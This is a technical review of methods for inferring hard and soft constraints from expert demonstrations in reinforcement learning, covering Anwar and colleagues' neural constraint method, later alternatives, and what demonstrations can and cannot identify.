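Training a policy is the slowest part of the method, so Anwar and colleagues update the network several times before they retrain the policy. In between, they reuse trajectories from the policy trained on an older version of the network, and weight each step by

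ω(s,a) = ζ_new(s,a) / ζ_old(s,a).

If an update halves ζ for some pair, each old visit to that pair counts half as much. These importance weights become unreliable when the new network differs greatly from the old one. The algorithm therefore estimates the KL divergence between the old and new trajectory distributions in both directions and stops updating when either estimate is too large.

The whole procedure is:

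1. Start with a random constraint network and a random policy.
2. Train the policy with PPO and the multiplier λ, using the current ζ.
3. Sample trajectories from the policy and compute their importance weights.
4. Update ζ with the gradient and the regulariser.
5. Estimate both KL divergences. If neither is above its limit and there have been fewer than ten updates since step 2, go back to step 3.
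6. Otherwise go back to step 2, until the planned number of rounds is complete.

The weights in step 3 are approximate. The exact weight of a whole trajectory is the product of ω over all its steps, divided by Z(ζ_new)/Z(ζ_old). In their derivation, Anwar and colleagues replace the product with each step's own ω and assume that Z hasn't changed. They justify this by pointing out that early stopping limits how much ζ can change.

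But small changes can compound over several steps. Suppose half of the old trajectories spend ten steps in some region, and ζ there falls from 0.9 to 0.55. The product of the ten ratios is 0.007 and Z has fallen by half, so under the new network only 0.7% of trajectories should still pass through the region. The step weights are 0.61, however, so the update is computed as if 31% still did, and it pushes ζ down about 40 times as hard as it should.

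Early stopping wouldn't prevent this. The paper's upper bound on the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is 2 log ω̄, where ω̄ is the average weight of a trajectory. In this example the bound is −1.37, which is impossible because a KL divergence can't be negative. The true value is 1.78. The mistake is in the appendix, which inverts the ratio in ω partway through the derivation. The bound in the other direction is correct and gives 2.43, just under the limit of 2.5 that Anwar and colleagues used. The correct value for the first direction is the logarithm of the average ω(τ) minus the average of log ω(τ), which is just as easy to compute. However, 1.78 is also well below the limit of 10 that they set for this direction.

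Even so, both techniques helped in practice. Anwar and colleagues ran the method on a simulated running robot with and without importance weights, with and without early stopping, and with different numbers of network updates per round. They concluded from five random seeds that importance weights and early stopping were both important. Approximate weights are evidently better than none, but we can't tell from this test how exact trajectory weights would have performed.

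### Does the policy sample from the right distribution?

A more basic problem is that the policy in step 2 doesn't produce the trajectories that the gradient requires. The model penalises a step by −log ζ/β, but the policy's penalty is λ(1 − ζ). With β and λ both equal to 1, the two are nearly the same when ζ is close to 1. At ζ = 0.01, though, the model's penalty is 4.6 and the policy's is 0.99, and at ζ = 0.0001 they are 9.2 and 1.00. A higher λ makes the policy avoid nearly forbidden steps, but it also penalises slightly doubtful ones much more than the model does.

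Anwar and colleagues argue in their appendix that the policy still converges to the maximum-entropy distribution over permitted trajectories. In the proof, they choose the best λ separately for each trajectory, which is 0 if the trajectory's cost is within the budget and infinity if it is not. This step is invalid because the training problem has only one constraint, on the average cost, and therefore one λ for all trajectories. It would be valid if each trajectory had its own constraint and multiplier.

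Suppose a driver can cross a river by a bridge, a tunnel or a ring road, and each route is a single step. The table compares the distributions at β = 1 with a budget of 0.1. These calculations don't appear in the paper.

| Route | Reward | ζ | What the gradient needs | What the proof claims | One λ, with the entropy term | One λ, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | −4 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
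| Tunnel | −5 | 0.7 | 66% | 0% | 30% | 33% |
| Ring road | −6 | 1 | 34% | 100% | 69% | 67% |

With one λ, the policy uses the tunnel on about a third of trips. The tunnel's cost of 0.3 is three times the budget, but the ring road brings down the average cost. The exact gradient requires trajectories that use the tunnel twice as often, and this mismatch can reverse the direction of an update. If the expert takes the tunnel on half of all trips, the exact gradient lowers the tunnel's ζ, because the tunnel's share of trips under the model is 66%. An update based on the policy's trajectories raises ζ, because the policy takes the tunnel on only 30% of trips.

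The error happens to help in this case. An expert driver who uses the tunnel on half of all trips is clearly allowed to use it, so a hard constraint can't be the reason for avoiding it on the other half. Maximizing the exact likelihood would still give ζ = 0.37 for the tunnel, because only a partial ban in the model can account for the driver using the tunnel less than expected. Practical training can therefore sometimes give better results than the theory behind it, but we can't rely on that, and the theory no longer describes what the network has learned.

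The last column corresponds to Anwar and colleagues' experiments, where 1/β is 0. The policy is then not rewarded for spreading its trajectories over several good routes. If two forbidden routes are equally attractive, it may take only one of them, and the network learns nothing about the other until a later round. By then the policy no longer visits the first route, so the gradient no longer keeps that route's ζ low, and updates elsewhere in the network may raise it again. For an expert who never makes mistakes, searching only for the most attractive violation is reasonable. But it is no longer maximum-likelihood inference with the exponential model, which the importance weights are still based on.

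Anwar and colleagues also explain that the budget must be above 0, because a sigmoid never reaches 1 and so every policy has some cost. Yet their table of settings lists a budget of 0.0 for every experiment. Unless this value is rounded, the cost is always above the budget and λ can only rise. With enough training, the policy would minimise its cost and ignore the reward. Training may stop before this happens, but the result then depends on the learning rate of λ and when training stops, rather than on the budget.

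All of these problems have a simple theoretical solution, at least when transitions are deterministic. If the policy maximises the reward r + (1/β) log ζ plus an entropy bonus weighted by 1/β, its trajectories have exactly the probabilities used in the gradient, without a multiplier or a budget. In practice, log ζ can become very large and negative, which may make training unstable. A fixed penalty also doesn't adjust to new tasks as the multiplier does. If a new task has much larger rewards, λ can rise until the agent satisfies the learned constraint again.

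### Three tests of learning

Anwar and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments. In each, the obvious way to earn reward breaks a rule that the agent doesn't know about.

LapGridWorld is a rectangular track on an 11×11 grid. The agent can move clockwise or anticlockwise and earns a reward of 3 each time it moves onto a tile with a golden dollar. The designers want it to go round the track clockwise, but an unconstrained agent earns more by stepping back and forth on a single dollar tile. This is reward hacking, where an agent obtains a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The observer had just one demonstration of 200 steps.

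HalfCheetah is a running robot with 18 state variables and 6 action variables. The reward is the distance it covers in either direction, and running backwards is easier. The true constraint forbids all positions with x below −3, so an expert has to run forwards. Ant is the four-legged robot with 113 state variables and 8 action variables. Its reward is for moving away from the starting point, and the constraint is the same. The observer had 10 demonstrations of 1,000 steps for HalfCheetah and 45 demonstrations of 500 steps for Ant.

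Anwar and colleagues measured performance in two ways. The true reward is what the agent earns in an environment that ends the episode as soon as the agent breaks a rule. The violation rate is the number of violations per time step in the simulator, where the rules are not enforced. Results are averages over 5 random seeds in LapGridWorld and 10 in the other environments.

They compared their method with two simpler ones:

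- The binary classifier learns to distinguish the expert's trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent. Its output then serves as ζ for training a constrained policy.
- The other baseline adapts generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a discriminator learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's while the agent learns to fool it. Here the agent maximises r + log ζ, where ζ is the discriminator's output.

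The new method and the GAIL baseline both reached the expert's level in all three environments, and the binary classifier did much worse. We would expect this if alternation is important, because a classifier trained only on an unconstrained agent running backwards has no examples of what the agent will try after that. The GAIL baseline does alternate, and its reward r + log ζ is also the one the exact likelihood would require at β = 1, although it trains ζ with a different loss.

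These results show that the method can handle many input variables, which no list-based method could have done here. But the constraints are very simple. Two are straight walls in one coordinate, and the third concerns the direction of travel on a track. The measures also can't detect a prohibition that is too broad. If the network wrongly forbade everything behind the Ant's starting point, the Ant would run forwards just as well, with a high reward and no violations. Testing whether the network has learned the wall or just "don't go backwards" requires an agent with a different task.

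### Transfer to other bodies and rewards

Anwar and colleagues did run such a test, using the constraints learned from Ant to train two new agents and averaging over five seeds. One was an Ant with two of its four legs disabled. The other was a Point robot, which has a different body and a different reward, for moving counter-clockwise around a circle of radius 10. Part of this circle lies beyond the wall at x = −3.

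Only the agents that used the new method's constraints reached the expert's level. Agents that used either baseline's constraints committed no violations, but they earned even less than an agent that ignored the constraints and whose episodes ended when it hit the wall. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the baselines forbid too many state-action pairs.

The GAIL baseline's poor transfer probably comes from its discriminator. When the agent behaves just like the expert, the best the discriminator can do is output 0.5 wherever they both go. This does no harm during imitation, because log 0.5 is the same penalty at every step. But Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints by training the new agent with a multiplier on the cost 1 − ζ. Permitted behaviour then has a cost of 0.5 per step, so with a budget near 0 the agent can only fail. The new method's regulariser pushes ζ towards 1 exactly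 where the agent and the expert overlap. The baselines, as Anwar and colleagues describe them, have no such term. Adding one to the GAIL baseline would have been useful, since the regulariser may account for much of the difference in transfer.

The Point test also relied on prior knowledge from its designers. Ant and Point have few state variables in common, so Anwar and colleagues repeated the Ant experiment with a network that received only the x and y position. This built in the assumption that the constraint depends on location, much as a designer might do when choosing a list of candidate constraints. The broken Ant test didn't use this knowledge, but the broken Ant's body and reward are much closer to the original. These tests are still the best evidence in the paper that the network learned something about the environment and not only about how the expert moves.

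### What later methods keep and what they drop

Anwar and colleagues named three limitations of their method: its formula for the trajectories holds only for deterministic transitions, it considers only hard constraints, and it needs a simulator. Liu and colleagues list many later methods that address one or more of these. For example, a 2023 method by Baert and colleagues combines continuous states with causal entropy.

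The alternation is the part of this method that has lasted longest. Liu and colleagues' survey defines the whole field by this loop between updating a policy under constraints and updating the constraints. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) describes the loop as a game in which one player chooses the constraint that best separates the learner from the expert, and the other finds the best policy that satisfies it. This version drops the maximum-entropy model and in return has guarantees for the safety and performance of the learned policy, even if the expert isn't optimal.

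Several methods from 2025 also alternate between learning the constraint and training the policy. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* trains a classifier to distinguish states the learner visits from states the expert visits, and trains the learner under the resulting constraint. It then uses this constraint to learn a control barrier function, which a controller can use to keep a system within a safe set of states. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, keep the maximum-entropy policy and train a multiplier along with it, but they present the task as imitation.

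*ILCL* (2025) keeps the two-player game but replaces the network with a formula in temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events. A formula can express the rule about mud and the kitchen, which ζ can't. In each round, the method looks for the formula that most penalises the policies from all earlier rounds, not just the latest one, relative to the expert. This should prevent the forgetting described above, where a route becomes permitted again after the policy has stopped using it. The 2021 method could easily be changed to do the same by storing old trajectories.

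The multiplier is more controversial because it gives training three nested levels, with the constraint depending on a policy that depends on λ. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth argue that the third level is unnecessary. If the class of possible cost functions includes every positive multiple of each of its members, the learned cost can absorb λ, and two levels are enough. The cost −log ζ meets this condition because it can take any positive value, so the original likelihood never needed a multiplier. The condition fails for the cost 1 − ζ, which can't exceed 1.

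Hugessen and colleagues keep the alternation but replace the 0-to-1 output with an essentially unbounded one. They also regularise the cost only on the expert's data, where it should be zero, and let it grow elsewhere. This seems more sensible than the 2021 regulariser, which also tries to reduce the cost of the policy's violations. They report that the simpler method matched or outperformed earlier ones on environments introduced in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Yue, Wang and colleagues also consider the three-level problem inherently complex, and examine whether ordinary reward inference could replace it in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

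SafeQIL, a 2026 algorithm by Papadopoulos and Vouros, keeps a discriminator that estimates whether a state resembles the demonstrated ones, but it never infers a constraint set or solves a constrained problem. It estimates the value of each action from both its reward and the safety of the states it leads to, and tries to keep the values of actions in unfamiliar states below those of similar demonstrated ones. An agent that has left the familiar area therefore still has a reason to return, whereas under the product ζ(τ) the whole trajectory already counts as a violation. They report that SafeQIL was safer than the 2021 method on all four of their tasks. However, it produces no separate constraint to inspect or give to another robot.

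Zhang and colleagues keep the neural constraint but drop the alternation. They object that alternating needs a lot of exploration, that the agent may break the true constraint while it learns, and that there are few guarantees of finding the right constraint. In the cartoon with the lion, the first policy has to take the lower bridge before the network can learn to forbid it, which is harmless in a simulator but not in the real world.

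Zhang and colleagues replace policy training with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which the best solution to a constrained problem must satisfy. Roughly, if a small change to the expert's trajectory would increase the reward, then some constraint must prevent that change. Their network learns to satisfy a simplified version of these conditions at each recorded step, and it also learns from the higher-reward variants that their dynamics model generates. In simulated tests, it recovered constraints better than existing methods that learn from fixed datasets. However, the variants stay close to the demonstrations, because a dynamics model fitted to an expert's data is probably unreliable elsewhere. If the lower bridge is far from the expert's route, the variants may never reach it, while a policy trained in a simulator would probably find it in the first round.

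## Soft constraints and their overlap with reward learning

Suppose a walker can cross a lawn, with reward −4, or follow the path around it, with reward −6. The walker takes the path on nine trips out of ten and crosses the lawn on the other. That one crossing rules out a hard constraint on the lawn, but an unconstrained walker at β = 1 would have crossed on 88% of trips. A soft constraint can explain this behaviour because it limits only the average cost.

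### The likelihood when the expert incurs some cost

If crossing has a cost of 1, and each unit of cost is worth λ units of reward to the walker, the maximum-entropy model becomes

P(τ) = exp(β(R(τ) − λc(τ))) / Z(λ).

Every trajectory now has a positive probability, so one crossing makes a very large λ unlikely but doesn't rule out the constraint. The likelihood is highest when the model's predicted rate of lawn crossings matches the walker's. At β = 1 this requires λ = 4.2, which raises the log-likelihood of the ten trips by 16.0 nats. If the walker had never crossed, the likelihood would keep rising with λ and approach the value for a complete ban. A hard constraint is therefore the limit of this model as λ goes to infinity.

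### Matching the expert's average cost

Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to continuous states and random transitions. They describe each state-action pair by features φ(s,a) that are never negative, such as the time spent on the lawn, and look for the policy that solves

maximise E_π[R(τ)] + H(π)/β subject to E_π[φ(τ)] ≤ E_D[φ(τ)].

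H is the causal entropy, E_π is the average over the policy's trajectories, E_D is the average over the demonstrations, and the inequality applies to each feature separately. The policy can be on the lawn at most as often as the expert was. The expert's average serves as the budget, so nobody has to choose one.

(The inequality in the paper has the opposite sign, which would require the policy to be on the lawn at least as often as the expert. The rest of the paper uses the direction given here. It also includes an extra allowance α, which is 0 in every experiment.)

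With one multiplier λ ≥ 0 per feature, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = E_π[R(τ)] + H(π)/β + λ·(E_D[φ(τ)] − E_π[φ(τ)]).

For a fixed λ, the best policy comes from the soft Bellman recursion with the reward r − λ·φ, so λ·φ(s,a) is the learned cost. Training works as follows:

1. Train a policy without any cost.
2. Sample trajectories from the policy and compare their average features with those of the demonstrations.
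3. Raise λ for every feature that the policy produces more often than the expert, and lower it for every feature that the policy produces less often. Replace negative values with 0.
4. Retrain the policy on r − λ·φ and return to step 2.

In the lawn example, λ rises from 0 to 4.2 and stays there. Step 3 is gradient ascent on the likelihood, exactly if the process is deterministic and on average if it is random. Baert and colleagues prove that the procedure converges when the states and actions are finite and the features are fixed. For larger problems, they replace the fixed features with a neural network that has up to 64 outputs and train it together with λ, but the proof doesn't cover this version. They first train the network to compress and reconstruct the trajectories, which gives it useful features before it learns a cost.

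### Results on a grid, robots and a motorway

In their first test, an agent moves around a grid but sometimes lands in a random neighbouring cell, whatever action it chose. As these random moves became more frequent, the new method earned slightly less reward and violated constraints slightly more often. Two older methods based on ordinary entropy failed when the randomness was high. McPherson and colleagues had not made this comparison. Causal entropy may not account for the whole difference, because the methods also represent the cost differently.

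The next tests used five simulated robots. The table gives the reward and, after the slash, the share of time steps with a violation, averaged over ten random seeds. The weight on entropy is 1/β.

| Setting | Ant | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Walker | Inverted pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/β = 0.00001 | 5985 / 0 | 3895 / 0 | 177 / 0.33 | 1647 / 0 | 27 / 0.22 |
| 1/β = 0.0001 | 7338 / 0 | 4085 / 0 | 257 / 0.002 | 1858 / 0 | 26 / 0.11 |
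| 1/β = 0.001 | 6057 / 0 | 3499 / 0.002 | 253 / 0.12 | 1746 / 0 | 32 / 0.12 |
| 1/β = 0.01 | 6228 / 0 | 2377 / 0.024 | 192 / 0.11 | 1732 / 0 | 29 / 0.17 |
| No pretraining | 7131 / 0 | 3609 / 0 | 165 / 0.22 | 1656 / 0 | 21 / 0.23 |

Pretraining helped most on Swimmer and the pendulum, while its effect on Ant was smaller than the standard errors. Baert and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001 for all five robots, and this weight gave the highest reward on four of them. If they chose it from these same results, the comparison with other methods is a little too favourable to theirs.

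In that comparison, the new method was about as good as the others on Ant, and earned more reward with fewer violations on HalfCheetah, Walker and the pendulum. On Swimmer it had the fewest violations, but the baseline adapted from GAIL earned more reward. The new method's advantages must come from the learned features or the tuning rather than from causal entropy, because the robots' dynamics are deterministic and the two kinds of entropy agree in that case.

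The same doubt applies to the motorway test, which uses recordings of German traffic and limits either speed or distance to other cars. The new method performed best by a large margin, and Baert and colleagues credit its handling of randomness. This is plausible, since other drivers are unpredictable, but the method also performed best in tests where nothing was random.

These tests provide little evidence about soft constraints, because the true constraints are fixed boundaries that the experts learned to respect. Some cars on the motorway are already breaking the rule when the recording starts, so even an agent trained on the true constraints can't avoid all violations, but the driver doesn't choose these. A better test would have experts who deliberately use a budget, for example by speeding on one trip in ten.

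### A price for each violation

*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) takes drivers who speed in an emergency as its motivating example. It uses "soft" in a different sense. Each violation carries a penalty, and the agent weighs the total penalty against the reward, with no limit on the average.

They write the constrained reward as the known reward minus a residual reward, R_C = R_N − R_R, where R_R is a weighted sum of features. The gradient for the weights is the average features that the model predicts minus the average features in the demonstrations. Baert and colleagues use the same update for λ, apart from the step that replaces negative values with 0. Learning penalty weights can therefore give the same values as learning multipliers for a limit.

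Their test grid follows Scobee and Sastry's, but each action has a 10% chance of producing a random move instead. A straight move subtracts 4 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 10, and each violation subtracts 50. With these rewards, an optimal agent would make up to 12 extra straight moves to avoid one violation. Hardly any detour on a 9×9 grid is that long, so most violations must be accidents, and the experiment is again close to a test of hard constraints.

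*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* converts each penalty into a probability that a constraint exists, so that constraints can be compared across environments. A penalty of 50 is large if a move is penalized by 4 and small if it is penalized by 400, so the conversion uses a logistic distribution scaled to the standard deviation of the learned rewards. The resulting probability mainly measures the size of the penalty, which isn't quite the same as the strength of the evidence for it.

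Glazier and colleagues also doubt that people trade off rules and goals optimally. They combine the learned penalties with a psychological theory in which a person attends to one attribute of the options at a time and builds up preferences until deciding. How often the person attends to an attribute determines how much it affects the decision. A designer can therefore adjust how much weight an agent gives a rule without relearning the penalties.

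### Making better policies too expensive

In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) point out that such penalties differ from the soft constraints of a constrained Markov decision process. A soft limit of 3 units of energy per trip, for example, allows an agent to use 5 units on one trip if it uses less on others.

Their method has no likelihood and no β. It keeps a list of policies and alternates between two steps:

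1. Find the policy with the highest reward whose expected cost is within the budget, and add it to the list.
2. Change the cost function so that the cheapest policy on the list becomes as expensive as possible, while the expert stays within the budget.

Since the expert is always within the budget, each new policy earns at least as much as the expert. If it earns more, it must exceed the budget under the true cost function, or the expert wouldn't have been optimal. Step 2 can therefore always find a cost function that puts every such policy over the budget. Chou and colleagues made the same argument about single trajectories. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the process ends with the expert's policy if no other policy earns the same reward.

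In practice, they replace the lowest-cost policy in step 2 with a weighted mixture of all the policies on the list, which is easier to optimise but loses the guarantee. Suppose the list contains two equally weighted policies, one using a bridge and the other a tunnel, and the budget is 1. A cost of 4 for the bridge and 0 for the tunnel gives the mixture the same average cost as 2 for each, but it leaves the tunnel within the budget. The next policy will then probably use the tunnel, which increases the tunnel's weight in the mixture. They report that the algorithm still converged in their experiments.

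Instead of using Lagrange multipliers, which tended to oscillate, they alternate between moving the policy back within the budget and improving its reward. They also give less weight to past trajectories that resemble the expert's, because otherwise the algorithm would push the cost of the same behaviour both up and down.

The method does not use β, so it avoids the problems that a wrong β causes. However, it treats the expert as optimal, so it must attribute ordinary mistakes to constraints. It also gives no measure, like the 16.0 nats, of how strongly the demonstrations support the result.

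### A fixed multiplier is a reward term

In the likelihood for a soft constraint, the cost appears only in R(τ) − λc(τ). If λ is fixed, −λc is an additional reward. Learning it when R is known is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning of a residual reward, which is how Glazier and colleagues describe their method. The demonstrations can't separate λ from c, since doubling one and halving the other leaves the likelihood unchanged.

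Baert and colleagues nevertheless claim that inverse reinforcement learning can't learn constraints. Their evidence is the GAIL baseline, which earned the highest reward on the grid but ignored the constraints. This seems to be evidence against only that baseline, because their own Lagrangian describes inverse reinforcement learning with one known reward term and weights that can't be negative.

The multiplier does change during training, but a broad enough class of cost functions can absorb it, as mentioned earlier. To prove this, Hugessen and colleagues start from the game in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*,

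max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π: J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc),

where J(π, f) is the expected total of f under policy π, and π_E is the expert's policy. The simpler problem leaves out λ and uses r − c. Setting λ = 1 in the full game gives the simpler problem, so the simpler problem can't have a higher value. If the class contains every positive multiple of each cost function, the simpler problem can choose λc directly, so it can't have a lower value either. The two values are therefore equal.

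The proof is correct, but a class that contains every multiple has no upper limit on cost. This breaks an assumption behind the performance guarantees for the original game. Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that methods using deep neural networks often don't meet the conditions for those guarantees anyway.

### Testing the method without a multiplier

Hugessen and colleagues tested the simpler method on the five robot tasks from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with five seeds and 5 million steps per run. They measured the reward earned before the first violation and the share of episodes with any violation. They compared methods on four summary statistics for each measure, including the mean and median.

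The basic version clips the learned cost to between 0 and 20. It had a significantly lower violation rate than the benchmark's implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method on three of the four statistics, while its advantage in reward was not always significant. The full version makes three changes:

- It replaces clipping with a penalty on the squared cost of the expert's own steps.
- It estimates the future reward and the future cost with separate networks.
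- It periodically resets the last layer of the cost estimator, so that the estimator can adapt as the learned cost changes.

This version was significantly better than Anwar and colleagues' method on all four reward statistics and three of the four violation statistics. Most of the improvement over the basic version came from the penalty on the expert's cost. The other two changes helped slightly, but only when combined.

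The results varied a lot between seeds. On three of the five tasks, at least one version of the new method earned clearly more reward than the older method at a similar violation rate, and on the other two the confidence intervals overlapped. A more serious problem with the comparison is that the new method trains its policy with soft actor-critic, while the older one uses PPO. Hugessen and colleagues tried the older method with soft actor-critic too, but none of six combinations of learning rates worked well across the tasks. They therefore don't claim that the simpler method is always better. But their experiments show that a method can learn these constraints without a multiplier, which contradicts Baert and colleagues' claim.

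### When a larger reward outbids the penalty

The equivalence holds for the environment where the expert acted. Suppose the walker's observer learns the penalty of 4.2 and uses it in other parks, where crossing the lawn saves more than 2 units of reward. The table shows how often an agent at β = 1 crosses if it keeps the penalty, if it adjusts λ to keep crossings at 10%, and if the lawn is forbidden.

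| Reward gained by crossing | Crossings with the penalty fixed at 4.2 | Crossings with a budget of 10% | λ needed for the budget | Crossings under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 4.2 | 0% |
| 5 | 69% | 10% | 7.2 | 0% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 10% | 12.2 | 0% |

All three agents treat crossing the lawn as something to avoid, but with the fixed penalty, a gain of 10 leads to crossing almost every time. A change in the dynamics can have the same effect. If ice makes the path so slow that its reward falls from −6 to −14, crossing also gains 10.

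The problem remains even if the walker never crosses the lawn. As with the constraint network, training hardly raises the penalty once the policy has almost stopped crossing. The learned penalty therefore depends on how tempting the lawn was in the first park, and is little evidence of how much temptation the walker would resist.

Yue and colleagues make this objection to the simpler method, which they call inverse reward correction. They prove that, for hard constraints, a cost function learned with a multiplier keeps an agent from choosing any forbidden state-action pair that offers a higher reward than the expert's choice in both the old and the new environment. A fixed correction to the reward has no such guarantee. The multiplier method's guarantee doesn't cover a forbidden pair that was unattractive in the old environment and becomes attractive in the new one.

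They also find that reward correction has an advantage. Their upper bound on the number of samples it needs is lower by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. These are upper bounds on the errors of two different quantities, so the real difference may be much smaller.

In their experiments on four grids, reward correction learned faster. They then raised the reward at the goal from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15 on the respective grids, and raised the chance of a random action from 5% to 10%. The agents with a fixed correction broke the constraints, while the costs of the agents with a learned cost function fell to zero.

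Hugessen and colleagues had already proposed treating the learned function as a cost in the new environment and finding a new multiplier for it, though they didn't test this. They claim that with this step their method transfers as well as the older ones. Yue and colleagues' grid experiments don't refute this claim, because they keep the correction fixed. In the lawn example, multiplying the learned cost by 2.9 would bring crossings back to 10% when the gain is 10.

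The remedy requires that the learned function never be negative, because the multiplier would otherwise also enlarge rewards for behaviour that the expert preferred. Yue and colleagues' definition of a reward correction allows either sign, while Hugessen and colleagues' design discourages negative costs. The agent also needs a budget, which in the lawn example is the expert's average learned cost of 0.42 per trip. If the network has wrongly assigned a small cost to a harmless place, the new multiplier enlarges that error by the same factor as the correct costs.

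For soft constraints, Yue and colleagues concede that a learned cost function no longer guarantees safety, although it still copes better with changes in the reward. It isn't always clear that the agent should resist such changes. If a gain of 10 means that someone is rushing to an injured child, most people would want the agent to cross the lawn, and the fixed penalty gives the right answer. An observer could find out which model fits by recording the same walkers when the gain from crossing rises to 5. If they cross on about 69% of trips, they are treating the rule as a fixed penalty, and if they still cross on about 10%, they are keeping to a limit on how often they cross.

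## What demonstrations can and cannot identify

No number of demonstrations can distinguish two constraint sets that forbid the same trajectories. The likelihood depends on C only through the normalizing sum Z(C), and both sets remove the same terms from it, so they fit any demonstrations equally well. Sets that differ only on unlikely trajectories are almost as hard to distinguish. If those trajectories have a total probability of 1 in 100,000, the two sets' log-likelihoods differ by only 0.01 nats after a thousand demonstrations.

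### A hole in a corridor

Suppose a corridor leads off a hall, and 40% of trajectories under the nominal model enter its mouth. Three quarters of these, or 30% of all trajectories, go on to a cell with a hole in the floor, which is the only forbidden cell. The other quarter turn back before they reach it. Each cell is a separate candidate constraint.

An expert who knows about the hole still enters the corridor and turns back on 10/70, or 14%, of trips, so ten demonstrations will all miss the corridor with probability 0.21. When that happens, forbidding the corridor's mouth raises the log-likelihood by 0.51 nats per demonstration and forbidding the hole raises it by 0.36, so the greedy algorithm forbids the mouth. No trajectory can then reach the hole. The mass that forbidding the hole would eliminate falls from 30% to zero, so no later step can select the hole.

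The evidence for this choice is weak. Over ten demonstrations, closing the mouth gains 5.1 nats and closing the hole gains 3.6, so the demonstrations are only 4.7 times as probable with the mouth closed as with the hole closed. One demonstration that enters the mouth and turns back would rule out that constraint, and the algorithm would then choose the hole. The algorithm would be more useful if it also listed other constraints with similar gains to each one it selects.

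The mistake does little harm while the building stays the same, because an agent that never enters the corridor never falls into the hole. But if builders open a second door at the far end, an agent sent to a cupboard between the mouth and the hole will use that door and fall into the hole, because C forbids the safe route through the mouth but allows the route from the new door.

The problem is worse if people can't turn round in the corridor. The 40% of trajectories that enter it then all reach the hole, so forbidding the mouth eliminates the same trajectories as forbidding the hole. The two candidate constraints therefore have the same likelihood, however many demonstrations the observer collects.

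### States from which failure is unavoidable

The mouth of such a one-way corridor is in the backward reachable tube of the hole, since anyone who enters will end up in the hole. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that the best policies for avoiding the failure set are also the best for avoiding the whole tube. Anyone who enters the tube must later fail, so a policy that never fails never enters it. The tube contains the failure set, so a policy that avoids the tube never fails. We therefore can't tell from demonstrations which of the two sets the expert meant to avoid.

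However, a short episode can end with the trajectory inside the tube, before the failure happens. The paper also defines the tube to include every state from which the worst possible wind would cause a failure, so a driver who accepts a small risk may pass through it unharmed.

The paper then proves that an ideal learner recovers exactly the tube. The proof compares an unconstrained policy, which has some chance of visiting every state, with an expert who has some chance of visiting every state outside the tube. A perfect classifier gives infinite cost to the states that only the unconstrained policy visits, which are the states in the tube. This is the trivial solution of forbidding everything the expert did not do, and it matches the tube only because the theorem assumes that the expert goes everywhere else. With few demonstrations, the same classifier would also forbid many safe states.

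The likelihood alone doesn't distinguish the tube from the failure set, but a prior that favours small sets would favour the failure set. The greedy algorithm may not recover the failure set, though, because the cell that eliminates the most trajectories may lie in the tube but outside the failure set.

The paper tests the theory on a simulated car that has a base speed of 0.6 and must avoid a round obstacle in the wind. An agile version of the car can change its speed by up to 1.5, and a less agile version by up to 0.7. Both have the same limits on how fast they turn. When facing the obstacle, the agile car can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest wind can push it (0.85), while the less agile car can reverse at only 0.1. The paper infers a constraint for each car from about 200 tasks and computes the true tubes with a numerical solver.

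The less agile car has a larger tube, and both learned regions looked similar to the true tubes. But according to the caption, the paper's accuracy scores measure agreement with the obstacle rather than the tube, so the evidence for the tube comes mainly from comparing pictures. The paper also notes that other studies commonly use agile systems, whose tube and failure set are nearly the same. This may be why the difference attracted little attention.

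The difference matters when another vehicle reuses the constraint. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop, and a lorry that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50. A constraint learned from the lorry therefore keeps the car twice as far from a wall as necessary.

The paper claims that a constraint learned from a moderately agile vehicle, such as a car, will also make a less agile one, such as a lorry, too cautious. This seems wrong. A lorry that plans safely never enters its own tube, which contains the car's tube, so avoiding the car's tube doesn't restrict it further. It is therefore best to learn from the most agile vehicle available, as long as it can do everything the others can. The paper's proposal to keep only what several learned constraints share gives the same answer in this case, although it may also remove some random errors.

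Sometimes a designer wants the tube, for example to build a safety filter, which changes a controller's actions only as much as safety requires. Such a filter must detect where failure becomes unavoidable, because a warning at the moment of collision comes too late. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses a control barrier function as the filter. In four simulated systems, this filter performed about as well as one trained on states with true safety labels. The tube is more useful than the failure set for the same vehicle under the same conditions, but the failure set is better for a different vehicle or for a person who wants to know where the trees are.

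### Forbidden places that nobody wants to visit

Demonstrations also don't show whether a place is forbidden if the expert would have avoided it anyway. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) formalizes this using an action's advantage, which is the extra reward from taking the action once and then following the expert again. If an action that the expert never takes has a positive advantage, something must have stopped the expert, so the method assigns the action a cost. It assigns no cost when the advantage is zero or negative, because the expert had no reason to take the action.

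On two of the four grids tested, the inferred constraints never fully matched the true ones, because some forbidden cells didn't affect the best route.

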